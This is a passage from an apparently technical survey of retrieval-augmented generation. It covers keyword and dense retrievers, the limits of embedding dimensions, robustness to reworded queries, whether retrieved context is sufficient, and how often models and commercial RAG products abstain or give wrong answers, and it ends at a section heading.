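The Parametric set has the opposite quirk. Gemini 2.5 Pro, with search, drafted every reference answer, and human annotators then checked, corrected or discarded the questions. With search, Gemini 2.5 Pro would probably score very high on this set, compared with 63.2% without it, partly because the checks removed many questions it had answered wrongly.

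Cheng and colleagues give one comparison of models with and without search on the same questions. For 932 of the Search questions, software took a simple question about an obscure subject and replaced the subject's name with a description. For example, "What is the birthplace of John Lennon" could become "What is the birthplace of Yoko Ono's spouse". Before the final filter, Gemini models of the time scored 30% on this group without search and 38% with it. This eight-point gain is far smaller than the gain on SimpleQA. Cheng and colleagues do not explain why, but a search for the whole question may find nothing useful if the model does not first work out whom the question is about.

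Models can still be compared within each half of the table. On Parametric, o3 answered slightly more questions correctly than GPT-5, but GPT-5 abstained more and gave ten fewer wrong answers per 100 questions. On Search, Claude Opus 4.5 gave fewer correct answers than o3 and about half as many wrong ones. Even with a search tool, the models in the table answered about 10–24% of these questions wrongly. Abstentions were also common, at up to 22.5%, so comparing accuracy alone would count many of them as errors.

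### Guessing about obscure things that exist

A closed-book model could avoid most of its errors on rare facts by abstaining whenever it knew little about the subject. Fan and colleagues tested when models abstain, using 350 short questions they wrote on art, research papers, geography, history and science. This was a side experiment to a benchmark of long answers, which a later section covers.

The art and research questions covered both invented items and obscure real ones, such as works by little-known artists at local galleries and papers with fewer than 50 citations. One question asks for the dimensions of "Surface 6" by Abir Karmakar, a real work, and another asks which gallery represents "Fragments of the Lost Meridian" by Aisha K. Belmonte, an invented one. Real and invented items shared the same question templates, so wording should not explain a difference in the results.

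In both subjects, models gave false answers more often about the obscure real items and abstained more often on the invented ones. Fan and colleagues suggest that an invented title has left no consistent trace in the training text, so the model has little to base an answer on. A real but obscure item has often left some traces, so the model may recognise a painting's artist without having learned its dimensions, and a guess then has some chance of being right. The HalluLens benchmark found a similar pattern with invented names.

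This is a hypothesis, because the experiment did not measure how often each item appeared in the models' training text. It fits Kandpal and colleagues' results, in which a handful of relevant documents was rarely enough for a correct answer. Each group also had only 50 questions, and results differed between models. GPT-5.2 abstained much more often when it reasoned before answering, especially on obscure real items, while DeepSeek's models abstained less often when they reasoned.

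If the explanation is right, a test that uses only invented names will make a model seem more cautious than it is on real queries. The broadband company, for example, is a real firm with a website and perhaps a few customer reviews. A closed-book model asked about its fee for customers who move abroad is likely to guess, because it may have learned the company's name and the sort of thing it sells, but not the fee.

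## Retrievers on unfamiliar queries

A document can prevent a wrong guess only if the retriever finds it. In Kandpal and colleagues' experiments, keyword search found the answer less often when the fact was rare. Retrievers that use embeddings have a further problem because the queries they receive differ from those they were trained on. This distribution shift lowers coverage (c in the earlier identity for wrong answers).

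### Matching words and matching meaning

BM25, the standard form of keyword search, adds up a contribution from each query word t that a document contains:

score = Σ IDF(t) · f · (k + 1) / (f + k · (1 − b + b · L/A))

Here f is the number of times the word occurs in the document, L is the document's length and A is the average document length in the collection. IDF(t) is a weight that is larger for rarer words, and k and b are settings, often around 1.2 and 0.75. In a document of average length, with k = 1.2, one occurrence contributes 1 × IDF(t), two contribute 1.375 × IDF(t) and ten contribute about 1.96 × IDF(t), so each additional occurrence adds less than the one before.

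BM25 needs no training questions. It gives an unfamiliar name a high weight, as it does any rare word. However, it misses pages that express the same thing as the query in different words.

A dense retriever such as DPR has to learn how to match questions with passages. It embeds questions with one network and passages with another, then compares the embeddings. Training raises each question's score with the passage that answers it and lowers its score with other passages, including some that BM25 wrongly ranked highly. This does little to teach the networks to distinguish two people whom no training question mentions. *Taxonomy of the Retrieval System Framework* (2026) suggests that names also cause trouble because a network that compresses a whole passage into one vector keeps common concepts and tends to lose rare details such as ID numbers and technical terms.

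### Simple questions about unfamiliar names

In *Simple Entity-Centric Questions Challenge Dense Retrievers*, Sciavolino, Zhong and colleagues (2021) compared the two methods on EntityQuestions, a set of questions they built from 24 kinds of Wikidata fact. For each kind, they used a template, such as "Where was [name] born?", to turn up to 1,000 facts into questions. The scores are top-20 accuracy, the percentage of questions for which at least one of the 20 highest-ranked passages contains the answer.

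| Questions | DPR, trained on NQ | DPR, trained on four datasets | BM25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 80.1 | 79.4 | 64.4 |
| EntityQuestions, average | 49.7 | 56.7 | 72.0 |
| What is the capital of [name]? | 77.3 | 78.9 | 90.6 |
| Where was [name] born? | 25.4 | 41.8 | 75.3 |
| Who is [name] married to? | 35.6 | 48.1 | 89.7 |
| Who is [name]'s child? | 19.2 | 33.8 | 85.0 |

DPR leads BM25 by about 16 points on NQ and trails it by 22 on EntityQuestions. The EntityQuestions templates suit BM25, though, because each question gives the entity's full name in a form that probably appears on the right page.

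Sciavolino and colleagues varied the names and the question patterns separately to see which caused the poor results. They grouped the names by how many Wikipedia links point to each. DPR did well on the most-linked names and much worse on names with fewer links, while BM25's performance varied less.

Fine-tuning DPR on up to 8,000 birthplace questions that shared no names or answers with the test raised its accuracy on birthplaces from 25.4% to 73.9%, close to BM25's 75.3%. Training on a different wording, "What is the birthplace of [name]?", worked just as well. DPR can therefore handle new names once it has been trained on that type of question. That may be why it handled new entities in the earlier study by Liu, Lewis and colleagues, where the NQ test questions came from the same search engine as its training questions.

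Most of the improvement came from fine-tuning the passage network. Fine-tuning that network alone gave 72.8%, and fine-tuning the question network alone gave 45.4%. Before fine-tuning, the passages that answer birthplace questions had vectors bunched close together, so the right one was hard to pick out even with a better question vector. Changing the passage network takes a lot of computation, because the whole corpus has to be embedded again.

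Training DPR on birthplace questions also lowered its accuracy on NQ from 80.1% to 62.8%, and its EntityQuestions average rose only to 56.2%. Mixing in NQ questions kept NQ accuracy at 70.8%, but the EntityQuestions average fell to 47.4%, lower than before any fine-tuning. The best of these attempts used a passage network trained on PAQ's more varied questions, with a separate question network for each kind of fact. It averaged 68.4% on EntityQuestions, still below BM25's 72.0%.

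Shavarani and Sarkar (2024), in *Entity Retrieval for Answering Entity-Centric Questions*, identify the entities in a question and fetch the documents about them, instead of comparing the question with passages. They report that this gives more accurate answers to entity-centric questions. Such a system has little to look up when the question is about returning a router from abroad.

### Other subjects and newer models

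EntityQuestions uses only Wikipedia. BEIR, which Thakur and colleagues released in 2021, was an early broad test of retrievers on subjects they had not trained on. Its collections range from a few thousand documents to millions. Sciavolino and colleagues report that dense retrievers did worse than BM25 on most of BEIR's datasets.

Later dense models have overtaken BM25 on some of those datasets. In *Investigating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation at the Query Level*, Perçin, Su and colleagues (2025) measured recall, the share of relevant documents that a retriever returned in its top five results. BGE-base, an open embedding model, beat BM25 64.6% to 35.9% on NQ and 71.8% to 60.8% on HotpotQA. BM25 still led 45.2% to 36.1% on BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions. A company with specialised documents could miss a gap like that if it looked only at an average over many datasets.

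Current embedding models still generalise poorly on harder queries. BRIGHT is a benchmark of complex questions that often share few words with the documents that help answer them. In *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard Even When Vector Retrieval Is Geometrically Easy*, Wikum, Mishra and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-Embedding-4B, a large open embedding model, on part of BRIGHT. For each question, the model could return as many documents as there were relevant ones. Its recall was 98% on the training questions and 24.5% on other questions from the same subjects. The training sets were small, and a different training method might have generalised better.

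### Combinations that no query can return

Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025) argue in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval* that more training would not fix every failure, because the length of the embedding vectors limits which combinations of documents a retriever can return.

Suppose the broadband company has four help pages and embeds each one as two numbers. Most embedding models scale their vectors to length 1, so the pages become points on a circle, say in the order returns, fees, moving abroad, billing. The query is another point on the circle, and its top two pages are the two nearest points. Those two are always neighbours, so at most four of the six possible pairs can come up, and "returns" with "moving abroad" cannot. Changing the order of the points only changes which pairs are missing. With three numbers per page, the points lie on a sphere and all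 six pairs are possible. Returning three pages instead of two would also include both pages the customer abroad needs, along with one she doesn't.

*Scaling Laws for Embedding Dimension in Information Retrieval* (2026) cites a general form of this limit, which follows from Radon's theorem. If a collection has more documents than the number of embedding dimensions plus one, it contains a set of documents that no query can separate from the rest.

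Weller and colleagues work out how many dimensions d a retriever needs in order to return every possible set of k documents from a collection of n. They require every relevant document to score at least 2γ higher than every irrelevant one. Then

d ≥ ln C(n, k) / ln(1 + 1/γ)

where C(n, k) is the number of different sets of k documents. The proof imagines one query vector for each set. Any two of these vectors must be at least 2γ apart, so balls of radius γ around them do not overlap. All the balls also have to fit inside a larger ball of radius 1 + γ. Comparing volumes gives at most (1 + 1/γ)^d balls, and so at most that many sets.

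For a million documents and a score gap of 0.2, the formula gives a minimum of 12 dimensions for sets of two, 425 for sets of 100 and 3,296 for sets of 1,000. The largest embeddings in research have around 4,096 dimensions, and web-scale search systems mostly use fewer than 1,000. This minimum depends on the gap. If any difference in score is enough, sets of k documents need only about 2k dimensions in a collection of any size, but that construction requires unlimited numerical precision.

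The formula gives a minimum, and more dimensions are needed in practice. Weller and colleagues also optimised vectors directly for every pair of documents, with no text involved. For 100 documents they needed more than 18 dimensions, where the formula gives 4. Extrapolating from small tests, they estimate that 1,024 dimensions can cover every pair among about 4 million documents, and 4,096 dimensions every pair among about 250 million. These estimates are rough, because a different training objective can solve the same problem in fewer dimensions. A later theoretical study, *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?* (2026), also experiments only with directly optimised vectors.

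No help desk needs every combination of its pages, and the theorem does not show which combinations a particular model will miss. Standard tests cannot show this either, because they cover only a tiny fraction of the possible combinations. Weller and colleagues give the example of QUEST, a dataset with 3,357 queries and 20 relevant documents per query. Its 325,000 documents can form about 7 × 10^91 different sets of 20.

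### The LIMIT dataset

Weller and colleagues built LIMIT to test the idea on ordinary language. It has 50,000 short documents, each listing things that an invented person likes, and 1,000 queries such as "Who likes apples?" Exactly two documents are relevant to each query. All the relevant documents come from a group of 46, which can form 1,035 pairs, and the queries cover nearly all of them.

The embedding models did very badly. On the full set, they struggled to find 20% of the relevant documents even in their top 100 results, while BM25 came close to a perfect score. A smaller version keeps only the 46 relevant documents:

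| Retriever | Recall in top 2 | Recall in top 20 |
|---|---|---|
| E5-Mistral, cut to 32 dimensions | 7.9% | 56.2% |
| E5-Mistral, 4,096 dimensions | 29.5% | 85.2% |
| GTE-ModernColBERT (several vectors per text) | 83.5% | 99.1% |
| BM25 | 97.8% | 100.0% |

Picking 20 of the 46 documents at random would find 43% of the relevant ones. No single-vector model reached 60% in the top two.

BM25's advantage depends on the wording. When the documents used synonyms, such as "spectacles" for "glasses", its score fell by more than 89% and it did worse than most of the embedding models. The score of Qwen3's embedding model fell by 39%.

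### Too few dimensions or too little learning

Scores on LIMIT rise with the number of dimensions, but the geometric limit cannot explain most of the failures. Weller and colleagues optimised the vectors directly and found that 12 dimensions were enough to represent the 46 documents and their pairs. A model with 4,096 dimensions has far more than it needs, so they take its failure as a sign of other weaknesses.

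A lack of similar training examples does not explain much of the low recall on LIMIT either. Fine-tuning an embedding model on LIMIT-style queries about likes that were not in the test set raised its recall in the top ten from near zero to at most 2.8%. Training it on the test queries themselves raised recall to 99.8%. So the model could memorise the right positions for queries it had trained on without learning where to place new ones.

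Wikum and colleagues measured this difference on 20 datasets. They kept the document vectors fixed and used the known right answers to search for the best possible vector for each query. On nearly all the datasets, some vector retrieved at least 95% of the relevant documents. The main exception was a set of COVID-19 queries with a median of 529 relevant documents each, where the theorem also predicts the most trouble. The trained models rarely retrieved 50% of the relevant documents. On LIMIT, Qwen3-Embedding-4B learned its training queries perfectly but scored 6.8% on the others, even though every relevant document had appeared in training.

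The 95% figure is the most the document vectors allow. To reach it, a model would have to compute the right vector from the query's text alone. Wikum and colleagues show that learning to do this can be very hard. They construct a task that a small network could do perfectly, but that a broad class of learning methods would need exponentially many steps to learn. In this task, "waterproof insulated jacket" and "lightweight waterproof jacket" share two words but need very different vectors. The task is artificial, so although it proves that such cases exist, real queries may not be like them.

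### Other ways to search

A multi-vector retriever keeps a vector for each word-piece of a text. It finds the best-matching document vector for each query vector and adds up the scores. A rare word can therefore match directly, much as in BM25, and a synonym can still match by meaning. Wikum and colleagues fine-tuned GTE-ModernColBERT, a retriever of this type, on LIMIT, and it scored 99.8% on new queries. *Retrieval Needs Multivectors* (2026) proves that on one constructed task, a single-vector model would need exponentially many dimensions. Weller and colleagues caution that few multi-vector models exist for queries that require instructions or reasoning, so success on LIMIT may not carry over to such queries.

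A slower model can also reread the candidates. Gemini 2.5 Pro, given all 46 documents and all 1,000 queries at once, answered every query correctly. With 50,000 documents, a first search usually has to narrow the list, and the slower model cannot recover a document that the search missed.

Searching several times can help when a query has separate parts. For the customer who has moved abroad, one search could look for the page on returns and another for the page on moving abroad, so neither search would have to find both. QAMAT+, described earlier, also searches more than once. Multiple searches would do little for LIMIT, because a query like "Who likes apples?" has only one part.

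### When the wording changes

Users also pad their questions, write them vaguely or misspell words. Perçin and colleagues tested how these changes affect each part of a RAG system. They had GPT-4o rewrite questions from three datasets. For example, "When does the Cannes film festival take place" became a long sentence about an internationally renowned event that attracts film-makers to a picturesque French city. They also used software to add typos to 10% or 25% of the words. The table shows recall in the top five results.

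| Dataset and retriever | Original | More formal | Padded | Vaguer | Typos, 10% | Typos, 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ, BGE-base | 64.6 | 61.7 | 55.1 | 51.6 | 50.0 | 34.4 |
| NQ, BM25 | 35.9 | 32.8 | 23.6 | 23.6 | 25.9 | 17.1 |
| HotpotQA, BGE-base | 71.8 | 69.3 | 66.9 | 64.5 | 62.9 | 47.8 |
| HotpotQA, BM25 | 60.8 | 54.2 | 44.7 | 49.4 | 54.3 | 41.9 |
| BioASQ, BGE-base | 36.1 | 34.8 | 33.0 | 30.2 | 30.4 | 27.8 |
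| BioASQ, BM25 | 45.2 | 37.9 | 25.0 | 33.4 | 35.9 | 29.9 |

Padding hurts BM25 most, probably because every extra word can match irrelevant documents. On BioASQ, it lowers BM25's score by 20 points and BGE-base's by 3. Typos hurt both retrievers. Perçin and colleagues conclude that keyword search withstands typos better, but BM25 loses fewer points than BGE-base only on NQ and HotpotQA, and on NQ it loses a larger share of its original score.

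They then tested three language models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on the same questions, first with no documents and then with only the correct ones. Typos sharply reduced accuracy without documents, but supplying the correct documents reversed most of the loss, especially at the lower typo rate. Vaguer wording lowered accuracy in both tests. Some of that loss may be unavoidable, because a rewrite that replaces "rapper" with "artist" can make the question too vague to have one right answer. Padding did little harm on NQ and HotpotQA, but it caused large losses on BioASQ even with the correct documents.

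In the complete system, accuracy on NQ rose and fell with the retriever's recall. On BioASQ, however, padding and vaguer wording in the queries barely changed which documents a dense retriever returned, but the answers got much worse. A better retriever would not fix that, so it is worth testing the parts separately before replacing one.

In *RARE*, Zeng, Cao and colleagues (2025) altered both the queries and the documents for 48,322 questions about finance, economics and policy. The systems they tested were least robust to altered documents, regardless of generator size. Some of those alterations removed the answer, a case the next section covers.

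### Keeping the index inside a model

In generative retrieval, a language model takes the query and generates the identifier of a relevant document, such as the title of a Wikipedia page. The model's parameters serve as the index, so the system needs no stored document vectors. *On the Robustness of Generative Information Retrieval Models* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) compared two such models, BART and CorpusBrain, with DPR and BM25. CorpusBrain had extra pre-training for this task.

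Their measure, R-precision, is the percentage of relevant pages among the top R results, where R is the number of relevant pages for the query. On NQ, after training on NQ, CorpusBrain scored 57.6, DPR 53.9, BART 48.9 and BM25 25.8. When the models had trained on HotpotQA instead, DPR fell to 41.2 on NQ, CorpusBrain fell to 33.4, and BART fell below BM25, to 18.8. The generative models, CorpusBrain and BART, had learned more that was specific to their training questions. After training on NQ, though, they scored well above DPR on TriviaQA, with 52.7 for CorpusBrain and 50.7 for BART, compared with 29.2 for DPR.

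Changes in wording gave similarly mixed results. On FEVER, a set of factual claims to check, misspellings lowered CorpusBrain's score from 81.4 to 26.0, DPR's from 52.9 to 24.1, and BM25's from 50.1 to 31.8, leaving BM25 with the highest score. On misspelled NQ questions, CorpusBrain kept a small lead.

New documents may be especially hard for a model that has learned its index. Liu, Zhang and colleagues trained on 60% of Wikipedia's pages, added the other 40%, and tested the retrievers on questions about the added pages. Across the question-answering datasets, DPR scored 41.8, CorpusBrain 28.3, BM25 28.2 and BART 20.9. CorpusBrain's score was 13 points lower than its 41.2 on questions about the original pages. BM25, which isn't trained, also dropped 12 points, which suggests that the new questions were harder or that the larger collection made the search more difficult. Liu, Zhang and colleagues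 conclude that generative models handle added documents well overall, but these results do not support that for question answering.

### Finding blind spots before users do

These tests all need queries with known answers, which a company may not have for a new collection. In *With Argus Eyes*, Taghavi, Modarressi and colleagues (2026) instead try to predict which entities a retriever will miss.

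The researchers took entities from Wikidata and used their related entities as queries. For a church, one query might be the Wikipedia paragraph on Romanesque architecture. The retriever ranks the church among 799 unrelated entities, and a place in the top 50 counts as a hit. An entity's retrieval probability score is the fraction of its related queries that produce a hit. Random ranking would give about 0.06, and Contriever, the dense retriever from the PopQA experiments, averaged only about 0.11. These queries are less directly related to the entity than real questions are, so the score probably understates how often a direct question would retrieve it.

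Entities with low scores tended to have vectors in the same regions, so a small model could estimate an entity's score from its vector without running any searches. It sorted entities into low, middle and high bands with 66–80% accuracy, depending on the retriever.

The repair, called ARGUS, scans each document for named entities and flags those with a predicted score below 0.3. For each flagged entity, it finds two Wikipedia introductions by keyword search. It either appends them to extra copies of the document or has a language model insert short explanations into one new copy. The index holds these copies alongside the original.

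Taghavi and colleagues tested eight retrievers using nDCG, a score from 0 to 100 that gives more credit for relevant documents near the top. On BRIGHT, appending the introductions raised scores by 3.4 points on average. The top-ten score of ReasonIR-8B, one of the stronger retrievers, rose from 15.0 to 21.4, a large improvement but still a low score.

Extra text alone did not produce the gains. On three BRIGHT subjects, the retriever BGE-M3 scored 10.4 with the original documents and 10.9 with random Wikipedia text added. It scored about 13 with explanations added for every named entity and 13.9 with explanations added only for the flagged entities.

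The broadband company's new signal booster has no Wikipedia page, so the company would have to write the explanation itself. ARGUS would probably miss the £40 rule, because it checks named entities and "a customer who has left the country" is not one.

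## Questions the documents do not answer

If the retriever misses the equipment terms, the generator still receives the closest passages the search found. *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence* (Chen, Hua and Xiao, 2026) gives the example of a question asking when the director of the film *Parasite* was born. One passage names the director, Bong Joon-ho, and another mentions an award the film won, but neither gives his year of birth. The generator can reply that the passages lack the answer, recall the year from memory or invent one. In the earlier identity for wrong answers, g is how often the generator answers in such cases, and e2 is how often those answers are wrong.

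### When a context is sufficient

Joren and colleagues call a context sufficient if and only if it supports some plausible answer to the query. "Plausible" means the right kind of answer, so the answer to a question about a birthplace must be a place. "Ali lives in Paris" is not sufficient for "What country does Ali live in?", because there is a Paris in Texas. It becomes sufficient if the context adds that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille. The definition doesn't require a reference answer, so a live system can apply it before anyone knows the right answer. A sufficient context can still be wrong, as the next section discusses.

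The team labelled 115 question-context pairs by hand, choosing hard ones, in which the passages often named the subject of the question without answering it. Gemini 1.5 Pro, given one worked example in its prompt, labelled 93% of the same pairs correctly. Checking whether the reference answer appears in the text gave the right label for 81%. Many of the coverage figures in earlier sections rely on a check of that kind, so they only approximate how often the passages contain enough to answer the question.

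Gemini then labelled three public datasets. The context was sufficient for 77% of questions in FreshQA, which comes with hand-picked web pages, but for only about 45% in Musique, whose questions need several facts.

### Right, wrong or no answer

The table gives results for the hand-labelled pairs, 63 with sufficient context and 52 without.

| Model | Sufficient: right | No answer | Wrong | Insufficient: right | No answer | Wrong |
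|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 84.1% | 1.6% | 14.3% | 9.6% | 50.0% | 40.4% |
| GPT-4o | 82.5% | 4.8% | 12.7% | 23.1% | 61.5% | 15.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85.7% | 11.1% | 3.2% | 9.6% | 53.8% | 36.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 77.8% | 4.8% | 17.5% | 7.7% | 73.1% | 19.2% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 71.4% | 3.2% | 25.4% | 9.6% | 55.8% | 34.6% |

All five models abstained on at least half of the questions the documents did not answer, but most of the answers they gave were wrong. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 50% of these questions and got about 80% of its answers wrong. GPT-4o answered 38% and got 40% of them wrong. Each question counts for almost two percentage points, so small differences mean little.

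On the larger public datasets, the stronger models often answered correctly without sufficient context, by guessing or from memory. Partial information in the passages can also be enough. One question asks which role an actress from *Claudine's Return* played in *Married... with Children*. The passages list the film's actresses but not the role, which a model may be able to supply from memory. A system that refused every question with insufficient context would lose these correct answers.

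### Whether retrieved text makes models abstain less

Joren and colleagues found that their models abstained less often when given retrieved text. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's abstention rate fell from 84.1% to 52%, Gemini 1.5 Pro's from 100% to 18.6% and GPT-4o's from 34.4% to 31.2%. The researchers suggest that any context, even poor context, makes a model more confident.

Retrieval is partly meant to lower the abstention rate, since the passages answer some questions that the model would otherwise have had to refuse. The number of wrong answers is more informative. Rashtchian and Juan (2025) report in *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation* that Gemma gave wrong answers to 10.2% of questions with no context and 66.1% with insufficient context. However, the first figure covers all the questions, while the second covers only those with insufficient passages, which may be harder. With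 retrieval, Mistral 7B abstained less on Musique but slightly more on HotpotQA, and gave fewer wrong answers on both.

Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, tested nine models on 1,188 questions. Half had answers and half were unanswerable, such as "How many eggs do tigers lay?" Letting the models search Wikipedia raised accuracy on the answerable half from 55.5% to 68.8%, but lowered the abstention rate on the unanswerable half by six or seven points, to 47.7%. Most of that drop came from one small model, Hermes3-3B, whose rate fell from 60.8% to 27.5%. The rate for the other eight fell only slightly on average, from 52.7% to 50.2%.

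Xie and colleagues also found that models abstained much more often when the search results included text indicating that the question had no answer. A help desk could therefore publish a page listing the topics it has no information about, such as interference with hearing aids.

### Telling the model to abstain

Telling a model in the prompt to refuse when the documents lack the answer does not reliably stop it from answering. Chen and colleagues told 12 open models, with 135 million to 32 billion parameters, to reply "unanswerable" in such cases. The models still answered 40.0–99.3% of the questions with insufficient evidence, and they refused up to 29.7% of those with sufficient evidence. Qwen3-14B, one of the more cautious models, answered 41% of the insufficient cases but refused 27% of the sufficient ones. The larger Qwen3-32B answered 49% and refused 12%.

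Setiawan (2026), in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, got nearly the opposite result. Three models of 3.8 to 8 billion parameters, told to abstain if the context was insufficient, answered at most 1% of questions when the answer was missing. The test design probably explains much of the difference. Setiawan's models had to fill in a field with either "answer" or "abstain" before anything else counted. He also replaced every passage that supported the answer with other passages the retriever had ranked highly. In Chen and colleagues' test, part of the evidence often remained, such as the passage naming the director of *Parasite*, which made it harder to notice that the rest was missing.

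The instruction had a drawback in Setiawan's test too. When the passages did contain the answer, the share of questions the models answered fell from 91.7% to 79.3%. Nearly half of the lost answers had been correct.

A model can also follow such an instruction too well. *In RAG We Trust?* (2026) describes a model that answered 83.7% of questions correctly from memory. Told to answer only from the context and given three true but off-topic passages, it abstained in all 147 runs. Even with normally retrieved passages, it was about six points less accurate than from memory. Asked which team Kaepernick played for, it named the San Francisco 49ers without documents and replied "Not enough information" with them. (The two conditions used different instructions, since a model with no context cannot be told to use only the context.)

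A strict instruction therefore does little harm on questions about one company's fees, but it can do a lot of harm on general-knowledge questions. *Evolve* (Hovagimian, 2026) includes a setting that either limits the model to answering from stored text or lets it add facts from memory.

### Judging the evidence separately

Joren and colleagues leave the generator alone and decide afterwards whether to release its answer. Their method has three steps.

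1. Estimate the model's confidence. For open models, they sample 20 answers and ask the model repeatedly whether each is correct. For commercial models, where that would be expensive, they ask for the two likeliest answers with a probability for each.
2. Label the context as sufficient or not. A 24-billion-parameter model called FLAMe reads it in chunks of 1,600 word-pieces and calls it sufficient if any one chunk is. This can miss an answer whose parts fall in different chunks.
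3. Combine the two signals. A logistic regression, trained on earlier answers, predicts whether the new answer is wrong, and the system abstains when the predicted risk is above a threshold.

Sufficiency is only one of two inputs, so the system can still give a confident answer when the passages are incomplete. The operator can adjust the threshold to get more answers or more accurate ones. Compared with using confidence alone, the method raised the accuracy of the answers given by more than five points for Gemini 1.5 Pro on HotpotQA when it answered about 70% of questions. The largest gain was just over ten points, for Gemma on the same dataset when it answered few questions. On Musique, where Gemma was right only 18.4% of the time overall, the sufficiency label gave no improvement.

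Training the generator itself to abstain worked less well. Joren and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral 7B on 2,000 Musique questions, replacing the answer with "I don't know" for 400 questions that had insufficient context. After fine-tuning, abstentions fell from 11.8% to 2.2% of test questions, and wrong answers rose from 59.4% to 74.8%.

A 24-billion-parameter checker is too slow for some systems. Chen and colleagues' alternative, RINSE, runs before the generator and takes 36.5 milliseconds per question. It combines three scores: whether the passages cover every part of the question, whether any passage offers an answer, and whether a small language model classifies the passages as sufficient when given them together. In pairs of cases built from the same example, one sufficient and one insufficient, RINSE scored the sufficient case higher 83.7% of the time, compared with 78.4% for a leading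 commercial model asked directly and 50% for guessing.

These figures depend on how the testers construct the insufficient cases. On SQuAD, counting how many of a question's words appear in the passage picks out unrelated questions 99.3% of the time. That rate drops to 57.3% when annotators write unanswerable questions about the passage itself. GPTCache's test had the same weakness because it also used unrelated questions.

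A system that detects missing information can also search again. *Unlocking dependable responses with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform's Agentic RAG* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2026) describes a Google product that checks the retrieved passages and a draft answer, identifies any missing fact and searches for it. If the first search finds only the ID of a project's server, a second can look up that server's specifications. In Google's own test, the product answered 90.1% of 824 multi-step questions correctly. The questions could be answered from the documents supplied with them, so the score does not show whether the product stops when the documents lack an answer.

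### Three commercial products and 18 missing answers

Companies often buy a finished RAG product and upload their documents to it. In *Why RAGs Hallucinate*, do Rosario, Younes and Pires (2026) tested three such products in August 2026, along with a model that had no documents. They asked each of the 1,000 questions in SimpleQA Verified three times. They collected one web document per question and uploaded all 1,000 documents to each product. Three language models from different companies graded the answers without being told which product had written them.

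A later check found that 18 of the documents did not state the fact they had been collected for, and that the fact appeared nowhere else in the corpus. Do Rosario and colleagues kept the questions about these facts to test what each product does when the documents don't contain the answer. For each product, the last column gives the share of the 54 trials on these questions in which it answered.

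| System | Underlying model | Right | No answer | Wrong | Answered when the answer was absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini RAG | Gemini 3 Flash | 96.8% | 0.2% | 3.0% | 98.1% |
| OpenAI RAG | GPT-5.4 | 94.8% | 3.3% | 1.9% | 22.2% |
| CustomGPT.ai RAG | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 86.6% | 11.1% | 2.2% | 16.7% |
| No documents | GPT-5.4 | 28.6% | 16.0% | 55.5% | n/a |

Retrieval cut wrong answers from about 56% to 2–3%. The cleanest comparison is between OpenAI's product and the model without documents, because both run GPT-5.4.

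When the answer was absent from the corpus, Gemini's product still answered in 53 of 54 trials, 33 times correctly and 20 times incorrectly. The correct answers suggest that it often drew on memory. The study by do Rosario and colleagues classifies all 53 answers as violations because nothing in the corpus supported them. OpenAI's product answered 12 times and CustomGPT.ai's 9 times, and each was right 6 times. Even with only 18 questions, Gemini's product clearly answered more often than the other two, but the difference between OpenAI's and CustomGPT.ai's could easily be chance.

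CustomGPT.ai also refused about 10% of the questions whose answers were in the corpus. In 89% of those refusals, its search had returned no citations. It seems to refuse whenever its search returns nothing, whether the document is missing or the retriever failed to find it. Gemini's search attached passages to nearly every request, and Gemini then answered.

The authors all work for CustomGPT.ai. They disclose this, have published their logs, and do not rank their own product first. The products differed in more than retrieval. They ran different underlying models, and Google's Gemini product used a cheaper Flash model because of a limit on requests. The OpenAI and Gemini products received an explicit instruction to decline if the documents lacked the answer, but Gemini's still answered nearly every time. CustomGPT.ai's product received no such instruction because its platform does not accept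 one with each request.

The corpus had one collected document for each question and covered 98.2% of the questions, which few help desks could match. Errors on the 18 questions it did not cover account for only 0.7 percentage points of Gemini's 3.0% error rate. If the corpus covered 60% of questions and each product behaved as it did here, Gemini's product would be wrong about 16% of the time and the other two less than 6%. This is a rough projection from 18 questions about public facts, and error rates could be higher for private facts.

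### Putting a price on a wrong answer

Gemini's product ranks first on accuracy alone and CustomGPT.ai's ranks last, because accuracy counts an abstention the same as an error. A scoring rule that Do Rosario and colleagues adapt from Kalai and colleagues gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −k for a wrong answer.

Suppose a system's answer has a probability p of being right. Its expected score from answering is

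p · 1 + (1 − p) · (−k) = p(1 + k) − k

Abstaining scores 0, so answering pays only when p(1 + k) − k ≥ 0, which means

p ≥ k / (k + 1)

With k = 4, a system should answer only if its answer is at least 80% likely to be right. A guess with a 30% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.3 × 5 − 4 = −2.5. With k = 0, a guess never lowers the score, so a system should always guess. Anthropic's net score, described earlier, uses k = 1. The products were given no information about the penalty, so the scores measure their normal behaviour and not how well they can follow a target.

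The scoring method used by do Rosario and colleagues also counts a correct answer as wrong if it was absent from the corpus. This affects the ranking, so the table gives each published score, then a slash and the score with those answers counted as right.

| Penalty k | Confidence needed | OpenAI | Gemini | CustomGPT.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.925 / 0.929 | 0.916 / 0.938 | 0.840 / 0.844 |
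| 2 | 67% | 0.904 / 0.910 | 0.875 / 0.908 | 0.815 / 0.821 |
| 4 | 80% | 0.862 / 0.872 | 0.793 / 0.848 | 0.767 / 0.777 |
| 9 | 90% | 0.757 / 0.777 | 0.588 / 0.698 | 0.645 / 0.665 |

In the published scores, OpenAI's product leads at every penalty k, and CustomGPT.ai's overtakes Gemini's somewhere between k = 4 and k = 9. The published gap between Gemini and CustomGPT.ai at k = 4 could be due to chance. If a correct answer counts as correct wherever it came from, Gemini's product leads at k = 1, and CustomGPT.ai's is still last at k = 9 and would overtake Gemini's only at about k = 13.

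A customer who wants the right answer has no reason to care where it came from. But a company that wants to know how a product will handle its private documents has more reason to use the stricter count, because a product that answers correctly from memory on this test may guess when asked about those documents.

### Low uncertainty without support

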